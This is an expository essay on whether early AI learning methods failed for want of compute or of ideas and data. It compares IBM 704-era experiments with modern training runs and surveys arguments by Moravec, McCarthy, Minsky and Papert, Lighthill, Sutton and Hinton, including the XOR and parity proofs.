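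A new flagship model doesn't always need more training compute than the last one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI was spending more on research computing overall.

### Cheaper arithmetic and larger budgets

Training compute can grow because operations get cheaper or because someone pays for more of them. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, which works out to about 10^18 operations per dollar.

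A rough figure for the 704 is enough to show how the gap divides. Suppose that an hour on the machine cost $300 around 1960, or some $3,000 in today's money. (This is an assumed round number for the sake of the calculation, not a documented price.) The 704 could do about 43 million floating-point additions in an hour, so one of today's dollars would have bought around 14,000 of them. Rosenblatt's simulations would have taken 17 hours and cost about $50,000. The two parts of the gap are then:

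- Price: 10^18 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 7 × 10^13
- Spending: $490 million ÷ $50,000 ≈ 10^4

The two factors multiply to give the 7 × 10^17 in the table. Of the 18 orders of magnitude, nearly 14 come from cheaper arithmetic and four from larger budgets. If the true hourly cost was three times higher or lower than assumed, half an order of magnitude would move from one factor to the other, and cheaper arithmetic would still account for most of the gap.

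On these assumptions, operations per dollar grew by about 1.6× a year on average over 65 years. The training compute of notable systems grew by about 1.5× a year before 2010. Because these rates are so close, budgets for individual experiments probably grew little before 2010, and most of the increase came afterwards.

Recent growth, by contrast, seems to come mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware's performance per dollar improves by about 1.35× a year. If training compute grows by 5× a year, spending on the largest runs must be growing by about 3.7× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper hardware then accounts for less than a fifth of the growth. Performance per dollar may have improved faster lately. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI figure of 49 per cent a year (1.49×) since 2023, which would raise the share to about a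 quarter.

Developers have spent the extra money on more chips and longer training runs. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's finding that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew by about 1.7× a year, the length of training runs by 1.5× and the speed of each chip by 1.4×. Together, these increased training compute by about 3.6× a year. That is below the 5× for language models, but the two estimates cover different periods and sets of models.

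Training times can't keep increasing for much longer. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027.

### Whether the operations are comparable

All these ratios count a 1959 operation as equal to a modern one, so we should check how much the differences between the two kinds of operation could change the ratios.

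The 704 calculated with more precise numbers than most training runs use today. Its floating-point numbers had 27 binary digits, apart from the sign and exponent, while the 16-bit format most widely used for training AI models has eight. Multiplying two numbers by the method taught in school takes one small multiplication for every pair of digits, which makes 27 × 27 = 729 for the 704 and 8 × 8 = 64 for the 16-bit format. By this measure, one multiplication on the 704 was equivalent to about 11 modern ones, or about 46 in an 8-bit format with four such digits. Adjusting for precision would therefore reduce the gap by between one and two orders of magnitude.

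However, a good argument against making the adjustment is that much of the 704's precision was wasted on learning experiments. The perceptron in the earlier worked example changed its weights in whole steps of 1, so it did not need 27 binary digits. A researcher would gladly have used a faster, less precise machine.

Whether to count integer and logical operations matters less. Counting the 704's simple instructions instead of its floating-point additions multiplies the early figures based on running time by about three and narrows the gap by half an order of magnitude.

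The single-purpose machines are harder to compare. The Mark I's figure reflects the length of a session and the size of the network, not the power of the hardware. The wiring combined signals from all the active units at once, but the speed of the motors that set the weights limited how quickly the machine could learn.

Counting operations also leaves out much of what makes a computer fast, such as how quickly it moves data between memory and processor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that chips can improve at running finished models by much more than their gains in FLOP/s suggest. Such differences affect how long a computation takes and what it costs, but not how many operations it requires.

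### The experiments behind the final run

Modern estimates generally cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers do a great deal of computing before that, including smaller trial runs and whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of total spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax.

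If operations were proportional to spending, counting everything would multiply the modern figure by four to ten. The true factor is probably lower. As Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors.

The early figures leave out preliminary work as well, and nobody knows how much computing Friedberg's whole series of experiments took. If the total was several times the figure in the table, the corrections to the early and modern figures would partly cancel. If only the modern figure needs correcting, the gap grows by at most a factor of ten.

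Preliminary work affects how we should interpret a failure more than it affects the size of the ratio. A modern developer can test many versions of a method on small runs, discard those that learn badly and do the large run with one that already works. Friedberg's best-known result came from an early version of his method, and he had few chances to find out what was wrong with it.

### Memory as a separate limit

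Memory limited the size of early networks, no matter how long a computer ran. The IBM 704's largest memory held 32,768 words, so a network with one weight per word could have had at most 32,768 adjustable connections, even without leaving room for the program. Magnetic tape could hold more, but reading weights from tape for every example would have been extremely slow.

By the rule of thumb of six operations per connection per example, one example would take such a network about 200,000 operations. A year of available compute would then be enough for

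3.8 × 10^11 ÷ (6 × 32,768) ≈ 1.9 million examples.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, about 12 million times as many as the 704 could hold in its memory. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10^14 times a year's work on a 704. By the same calculation as before, this compute corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^13 examples, each a fragment of text to predict. That is around 8 million times as many as the 704 could have processed in the year. In orders of magnitude, roughly half of the compute gap therefore comes from larger networks, which a longer run on the 704 could not have provided.

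## The view that early methods failed for want of compute

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford, was trying to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of images. The laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow to do even this in real time, so the work of a whole nervous system had to be even further beyond its capacity. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were big enough for human-level AI. Moravec came to believe they were not, and he tried to calculate how much bigger they would need to be.

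### A million times too small

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the PDP-10 with human vision. His unit of work was one simple operation on a picture of a million points, such as subtracting the local average from every point. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, and by his estimate the visual cortex is thick enough to perform about 1,000 such operations on each. That makes 10,000 operations per second. The PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds for one operation on a picture a sixteenth of the size, or 160 seconds for a full one. It therefore fell short by a factor of

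10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million.

Moravec divided his estimate by ten because a program can skip parts of the picture that don't matter. Even then, vision alone would need the computing power of at least 100,000 PDP-10s.

His second calculation compared how much new information the whole brain and the PDP-10 could produce. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The PDP-10 could produce at most 10^7 bits per second, so the brain's rate was again millions of times higher. The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second compares upper limits and nobody knows how much of the brain's possible activity is useful.

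Moravec compared AI's need for compute to early aircraft's need for power. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight, and better wings could only partly make up for that. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. He also thought that engineers learn most about wings once they have a bad aeroplane to experiment with. In the same way, faster computers would let AI researchers run schemes that were then impractical, compare them, and improve the ones that worked. If this is right, a shortage of compute also causes a shortage of good ideas, because researchers can't find out which of their ideas are good. That makes it harder to tell whether early methods failed for want of compute or for want of good ideas.

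He also doubted that the ideas were especially hard to find. Octopuses and birds evolved intelligence separately from mammals. He described a film of an octopus working out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He argued that if evolution had found workable designs several times by trial and error, engineers should be able to find one too.

### From the retina to the brain

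By the 1990s Moravec had a better-known estimate, which Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. He gave speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The calculation has four steps:

1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
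2. It does this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

The first three steps compare two systems that do roughly the same thing. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. Anders Sandberg objected to it in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the total to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But when he counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he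 got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution could as easily build two small neurons as one large one, so the number of neurons means little.

The estimates therefore range over four orders of magnitude. Even the lowest is about 25 million times the IBM 704's 40,000 instructions per second. By Moravec's figures, one neuron is equivalent to about 1,000 instructions per second, so a 704 was equivalent to about 40 neurons. In 1976 he had estimated that most animals that stay fixed in one place have about a hundred neurons.

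The retina calculation estimates the speed needed to run something like a brain, not the computation needed to train one. A crude conversion is to suppose that a machine of that speed learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10^23 operations. That is about 11 orders of magnitude more than a 704 could perform in a full year, and about one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The conversion makes the large assumption that the machine would learn as efficiently as a person does.

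### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1976 Moravec expected that within about ten years a million dollars would buy the power of a million PDP-10s, which would have put human-level machines within reach by the mid-1980s. That forecast failed. In the same essay, he admitted that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results were "embarrassingly sparse". This looks like evidence against him, because if computing power had grown a thousandfold without matching results, something else must have been missing.

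Moravec replied in 1998 that AI researchers had never had access to the faster machines. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Cost, by Moravec's account | Speed, by Moravec's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer of 1998 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
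| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | not stated | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The field used its gains in computing to buy cheaper machines for more people. Funding was tight, the number of research groups grew, and each group bought what it could afford. Moravec also partly blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

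Available compute grew somewhat more during the plateau than Moravec suggested. The IBM 704 ran at only about 0.04 MIPS, so the typical machine became about 25 times faster by 1990. Researchers with their own workstations could also run them for weeks, while PDP-10 users had to share a machine, which Moravec estimated left each with a tenth of its power. Together, these changes may have increased the compute available to one researcher a few hundredfold. That is still far less than 100,000-fold, and his general account is consistent with the lack of growth between Rosenblatt's simulations of 1960 and the backpropagation work of 1986.

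The freeze ended after 1990, and individual AI programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec thought that ideas long dismissed as barren were starting to work. His most useful example for judging learning methods is reading printed text. At about 10 MIPS, the good programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters and did very little learning. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Hand-written programs suited small machines because a skilled programmer could avoid wasting instructions, but larger machines could run programs with more adjustable settings than anyone could tune by hand.

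Speech recognition followed the same course. Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon system from 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, and could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Faster machines and larger datasets arrived together, so it's impossible to tell from the date of the success which mattered more.

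### Chess kept its supercomputers

If a shortage of compute held AI back, a branch of the field that escaped the shortage should have kept improving. Moravec identified computer chess as such a branch. Chess machines brought so much publicity that IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored them at one time or another. Some chess programs ran on supercomputers that manufacturers were testing before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories.

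Chess programs improved as hardware got faster. On Moravec's chart, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956, which is very weak play, to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a program could examine grew ten-million-fold.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate for the brain. Its 256 special chips examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was worth

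200 million × 16,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. This is one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could put one-thirtieth of his brainpower to effective use at chess. But nothing supports that fraction apart from the match itself. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, a third would have sounded nearly as plausible.

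Chess is better evidence for the history than for the brain estimate, because it developed over the same decades as the stalled branches of AI. But the comparison is imperfect. Sponsors paid for programmers and chip designers as well as machine time, and Moravec credited some of the progress to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. More importantly, the programs chose moves by looking ahead, and a faster machine can always look further. Nobody had shown that the learning methods of the 1950s would gain in the same way. Chess shows that a lack of compute can hold back a method that improves with more of it, but it doesn't show which other methods would improve.

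### Would pooling the machines have helped?

If Moravec's argument meant that progress depended on the speed of a typical researcher's machine, the economist Robin Hanson wrote, the field could have progressed faster by spending its money on supercomputers for a few people and firing everyone else. If progress depended instead on the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed figures for that machine, but he had shown only what a typical one could do.

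Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, even if it had pooled its budgets over decades. He said that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the sites would have given the researchers there 100 times as much power. He called this "about a seven year advantage", since computer power was then doubling every year. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that even after such a cut, each of those researchers would have ten times as much money as before, because a tenth of the funding would go to a hundredth of the researchers.

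Moravec then imagined 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS computers who need 100 million MIPS for human-level AI. Their machines must become a million times faster, which takes 20 years if power doubles every year. If only ten researchers share the same computing budget, each has 100 times as much power and reaches the target in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck and therefore require many attempts.

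On that account, compute is only one limit on progress, which also needs many people trying many things. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but he maintained that computer power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time. Hanson wanted a formula for how the number of successful trials depends on both machines and people. Without one, he noted, the sensible plan might be to stop research and hire millions of researchers once the hardware was cheap.

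For the experiments of the 1950s, the size of the possible gain matters more. The larger of those experiments used about 18 orders of magnitude less compute than a modern training run. A hundredfold advantage is two orders of magnitude, so pooling would have made little difference to the gap.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to depend on computing power. They chose problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, so success in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered that these researchers had mistaken conscious thought for all of thought. He argued that most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed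 up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec never fully answered, though he did say that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

### Which methods gain from more compute

Two decades later, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, made a narrower claim. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run over methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers tend to plan as if available computation were fixed, so building in what they know seems best, and it does help at first. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

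His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more calculation beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid large searches, but the major advances came from search and from programs that learned by playing against themselves.

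Sutton's claim covers only two kinds of method, search and learning, which seem to keep improving with more compute, so his argument favours Friedberg and Rosenblatt over the symbolic programmers of their day. But "learning" covers many procedures, and his examples leave out those that lost to other learning procedures. He also wrote that speech recognition advanced when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". It took research to find that means, and a faster machine would not have supplied it.

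Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) adds that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. So the kind of machine matters as well as its speed. Moravec ran into this problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors were slow to exchange data, and the program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the workstation on his desk.

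### Hinton on backpropagation

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, applied the argument to his own field. Most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets, in which each example comes with the right answer, hundreds of times too small. He called this "a practical limitation not a theoretical one". In his January 2015 slides for *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he raised both figures, saying that the computers of 1986 had been millions of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small.

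The figure for computers thus grew about a thousandfold in three years. The two talks may refer to slightly different periods, but more likely neither figure was a measurement. Hinton was looking back from networks that worked, and those networks kept getting bigger. The larger figure fits the record reasonably well. If the experimenters of 1986 had used a machine a million times faster for the same time, they would have done about 7 × 10^14 operations. The trend in record-setting systems reached about half that by 2009, the year a deep network beat the best earlier result on a standard speech test.

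Hinton's lists also include two faults that had nothing to do with the size of the machine and could be fixed with little extra computation. One was that the starting weights were usually too small. Backpropagation sends the error signal back through the weights, and small weights shrink it at every layer. If each layer passes on a tenth of the signal, only a hundred-thousandth is left after five layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn. The other fault was the rule that turned a unit's total input into its output. Networks train much more easily with a simpler rule that passes positive totals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

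In the same lecture Hinton told a story that fits the compute explanation badly. He, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams tried backpropagation in 1981, but it didn't work very well on their first problem and they abandoned it. When he went back to the same problem in 1985, it worked pretty well. Computing power doubled every 18 months to two years in that period, so hardware alone would have given him about four to six times as much compute. Something else had probably changed, perhaps only how carefully he set up the experiment.

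Even so, backpropagation is the best example of why an early failure is unreliable evidence against a method. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of a rival method, bet that nobody would be using large neural networks trained this way by 2005, and he lost.

Samuel Albanie, who now works on testing AI systems, is a more recent convert. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) calls his position the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its makers had greatly increased the compute used in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The comparison is useful because both approaches faced the same problem at the same time. But more pretraining usually means more data as well as more arithmetic, so, as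 with Sphinx II, we can't separate their effects.

### An excuse that fits every method

Suppose a method needs 10^15 operations to succeed at a task, and someone tries it with 10^9. The attempt will fail whether the method is sound or worthless, so a failure with so little compute is very weak evidence about the method.

The same argument could excuse any failed method, because no failure on an existing machine can prove that a bigger one would not have worked. The argument therefore needs evidence that the method's results improve with more compute. Such evidence existed for chess programs for forty years, and it exists for backpropagation now. More compute cannot help if a proof shows that the method is incapable of the task. Rosenblatt proved this of perceptrons without a middle layer for some tasks.

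Friedberg's learner is difficult to explain by a lack of compute. Moravec's estimate for the brain doesn't account for its failure, because that estimate is for human-level performance and the learner was struggling to combine two bits. The learner also did worse than random search on the same machine, so anyone who blames a lack of compute would have to show that the learner gains more from extra compute than random search does. Only longer runs of both, on harder tasks, could test that.

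## The view that ideas and data were missing

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, did not accept that AI was mainly short of computing power. In his one-page *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. These claims are separate, since someone could accept the first and still think that the right ideas would need much bigger machines.

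McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own figures. At 160 seconds for each of the 1,000 operations that Moravec thought vision needed, a PDP-10 could process a whole picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model would need only nine hours. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to show it slowly on a single picture. But nobody knew which 1,000 operations would turn a picture into a description of a scene.

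This test is less fair to a method that has to learn the operations from examples, because a computer that is fast enough to run a known program may still be too slow to learn one. At 44 hours per picture, training on a million pictures would have taken a PDP-10 about 5,000 years.

McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 has held up fairly well. The systems that now describe pictures and write text rely on backpropagation and on network designs that researchers had not yet worked out. He was less successful at guessing where the missing ideas would come from. He took Moravec to be arguing for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, and he rejected that argument because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can.

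McCarthy's claim about existing computers has held up less well. After fifty years of better programming, nobody has brought a PDP-10 near human-level intelligence. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. A computer running a million operations per second would need more than nine days to produce one token, even if the model's weights fitted into memory. A program that needs far less computation might still exist, so this does not strictly refute McCarthy. He also allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. Moravec recalled him joking that the field needed breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins.

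### A search with no slope to follow

Marvin Minsky argued in 1961 that better hardware alone would not solve the field's problems. A complete search of chess involves some 10^120 move choices. Minsky concluded that even a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to finish it. A program therefore needs a way to use the results of early attempts to choose later ones.

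Hill-climbing was the obvious candidate. Its great advantage, Minsky explained, was that the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. He thought the mesa phenomenon, in which most small changes leave the score the same, was a more serious obstacle on very difficult problems than the usual worry of getting stuck on a minor peak.

A small change to a weight can leave the output of a threshold unit, the building block of the perceptron, unchanged. For example, a unit that fires when its weighted sum is above zero will not fire at a sum of −0.3. If a slight increase in one weight brings the sum to −0.2, the unit still doesn't fire. If the threshold is replaced with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum, the same change raises the output from 0.426 to 0.450, so the effect of the weight can be measured.

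Rosenblatt's learning rule avoided the problem because it adjusted only the last layer, where the right answer is known. Backpropagation adjusts every layer, but it needs a slope, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used a smooth curve in 1986. The curve takes only a few extra operations per unit, so it counts as a missing idea whether or not a computer of 1960 could have run the whole method.

Credit assignment is harder to classify. Minsky asked readers to suppose that a million decisions contribute to winning a chess game. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works if the decisions are nearly independent, but he thought machines built this way could solve only weak problems. When decisions depend on one another in hierarchies, he expected running times to become "fantastic".

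If a single choice raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, a player needs around two million games with each option before the difference clearly stands out from luck. Playing that many games was out of reach for an IBM 704 but is feasible now. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from about five million games against itself. It learned from wins and losses, but it also searched ahead at every move and learned from what the search found, much as Samuel's checkers program had done. More compute and a good way of assigning credit both contributed to its success.

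Minsky suggested several remedies for the problem he had described. A program could earn rewards for reaching partial goals, or learn which signals usually come before a reward and treat them as rewards. A teacher could also present problems in order of difficulty, so that the program could build each solution from earlier ones. The alternatives he saw were to give the program a lot of knowledge at the start or to have it explore on the scale of biological evolution.

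He did not expect gradual, statistical learning to be central to intelligent machines. He was wrong about this, since today's largest models learn through small corrections averaged over enormous numbers of examples.

### What a threshold unit cannot compute

Some limits do not depend on how long training lasts. The best-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt gave a similar example, but its limit holds only when the threshold is fixed at zero. With both weights at −1 and the threshold at −1.5, a unit fires for either input alone and stays off when both are on. This unit still does not compute XOR, because it also fires when neither input is on.

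To prove that no other setting works, call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above t. XOR then requires:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: a > t
- only the second on: b > t
- both on: a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line.

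In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) applied the same reasoning to pictures. Their perceptron takes a weighted vote among simple yes-or-no tests, and in one version each test uses only the points inside a small circle. They asked whether such a machine could determine if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

They drew a long figure in two pieces, with ends that could each take two forms. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, so either change must raise the total vote above the threshold. Changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. But no single test covers both ends, so the two increases add up and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

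### Parity and the order of a task

Minsky and Papert also measured how far a task can be broken into small parts. They defined a task's order as the smallest number k for which a weighted vote can do the task using tests that each depend on at most k input points. XOR has order 2. If the inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, x + y − 2xy gives the right answer, but the last term depends on both inputs.

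A task can have low order without looking easy. Deciding whether a figure is convex, with no dents or holes, has order 3. A figure is convex unless two of its points have a point between them that lies outside the figure, so testing three points at a time is enough.

Parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is black, is as far from this as possible. Its order equals the total number of points, and Liu, in *reading perceptron book*, sets out the proof in modern terms:

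1. Parity depends on how many points are black, not on which ones. If a perceptron computes it, the same perceptron with its points relabelled does too, and so does the average of all the relabelled versions.
2. In this average, the total vote depends only on the number of black points, m. It is a polynomial in m, and its degree is no higher than the largest number of points that any test looks at.
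3. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. This requires a degree of at least n.

At least one test must therefore look at all n points. For a machine like the Mark I, with 400 light sensors, no number of tests that each look at 399 points would be enough. Allowing wider tests removes the theoretical obstacle, but the weights needed then grow very quickly with the number of points.

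Few practical tasks are like parity, where changing any single point reverses the answer, but connectedness is harder to dismiss. Minsky and Papert wrote that a perceptron judging whether a figure is connected on a grid of 100 by 100 points would need tests that each cover many hundreds of points. Liu explains that they also showed how a simple step-by-step program can decide this by moving around the figure and remembering only two positions. An ordinary computer of the time could have run such a program. For this task, choosing a suitable procedure matters far more than having a large machine.

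### What the book left open

A network with a trained middle layer can compute XOR. One middle unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew about such networks. Their list of perceptron families includes "Gamba perceptrons", in which each test is a threshold unit that can take the whole picture as input.

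Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert gave their intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and said that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem. They did not prove that many-layered networks would fail, but many readers took the book as a much broader proof than it was. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, excerpted in the Daily Papert, Papert retold neural network researchers' complaint as a version of Snow White in which he and Minsky showed the world a pig's heart and passed it off as the princess's.

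Minsky and Papert's evidence from experiments bears more directly on compute. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptrons and similar machines, which usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems became harder. They added that making the machines larger or running them for longer usually didn't help much. If so, researchers had already tried adding compute. But Minsky and Papert gave no figures, and the increases that anyone could try in the 1960s were tiny compared with the 18 orders of magnitude that came later.

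They were also unimpressed by the proof that a perceptron will eventually find a correct setting of its weights if one exists, because a machine that tries every possible setting will find one too. They wanted to know how much faster the perceptron learns than exhaustive search or random guessing. Minsky raised the same objection to Friedberg's learner. In their view, "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and they gave Samuel's program as an example of a learner whose features suited its task.

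In 1988, after backpropagation had revived interest in networks, Minsky and Papert reissued the book with a new prologue and epilogue. According to Liu, they did so because they thought people had failed to learn its lesson and were repeating history. Networks could now learn XOR and small versions of parity, but in the epilogue Minsky and Papert doubted that such small demonstrations would scale, because hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems and almost always became impractical on large ones.

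The doubt that neural networks would scale was reasonable in 1988, when demonstrations often used only a handful of units. It proved wrong for speech, images and language, where larger networks with more training data kept improving. It was right about some tasks, such as parity, which is still difficult for networks to learn as the number of inputs grows.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

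James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, criticised much of the field, not just one kind of machine as Minsky and Papert had. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view, and his survey appears with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, so a computer a million times faster can search only six steps further. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that worked succeeded because their authors had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge. One of his examples was DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to infer the structure of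 a molecule from measurements of its fragments.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years. They had developed heuristics, or rules for deciding where to look first, to avoid searching everything. He thought nobody could yet know how much such rules would help. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied similarly but admitted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general rules for proving theorems. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, mentioned a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael as one general principle that researchers had found. The theorem shows when a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance is still certain to find the shortest route.

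Theorists soon gave the worry a firmer basis by finding that many of AI's central problems were "NP-complete" or worse, as Communications of the ACM recounts. No known method avoids exponential growth in computing time on the hardest cases of such problems. Many everyday cases are much easier, however, so this doesn't show that practical programs must fail.

The history of games after 1973 supports each side in part. McCarthy expected that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns and divide a position into separate problems, as well as search better. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly through very fast search, which counts against McCarthy's view. His view fits Go better, because search alone never reached professional level, and the programs that reached it used neural networks trained to judge positions.

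Lighthill himself gave some evidence for the compute explanation. He listed limited computer power among the reasons why robots worked only in table-top worlds of coloured blocks, and he was discouraged by how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned his report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. That is a reason for caution about which disappointments he chose to discuss, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion.

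Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". He also thought a program could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if its vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Both judgements proved wrong within about 25 years, and in both cases the successful systems learned from large collections of examples.

### Too few examples

For speech, a research group at IBM got its examples from legal documents that the company had turned into 100 million machine-readable words while defending itself against antitrust actions. The group used such text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another, instead of writing rules of grammar, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. In the mid-1980s, Bell Laboratories began training neural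 networks on handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

The early learning machines had very little data by comparison. The Mark I was trained on an estimated 225 patterns of 400 bits each, which comes to 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. If each token counts as one example, Meta's model was trained on about 70 billion times as many examples as the Mark I. A labelled picture is not equivalent to a fragment of text, but no sensible adjustment would remove a difference of that size.

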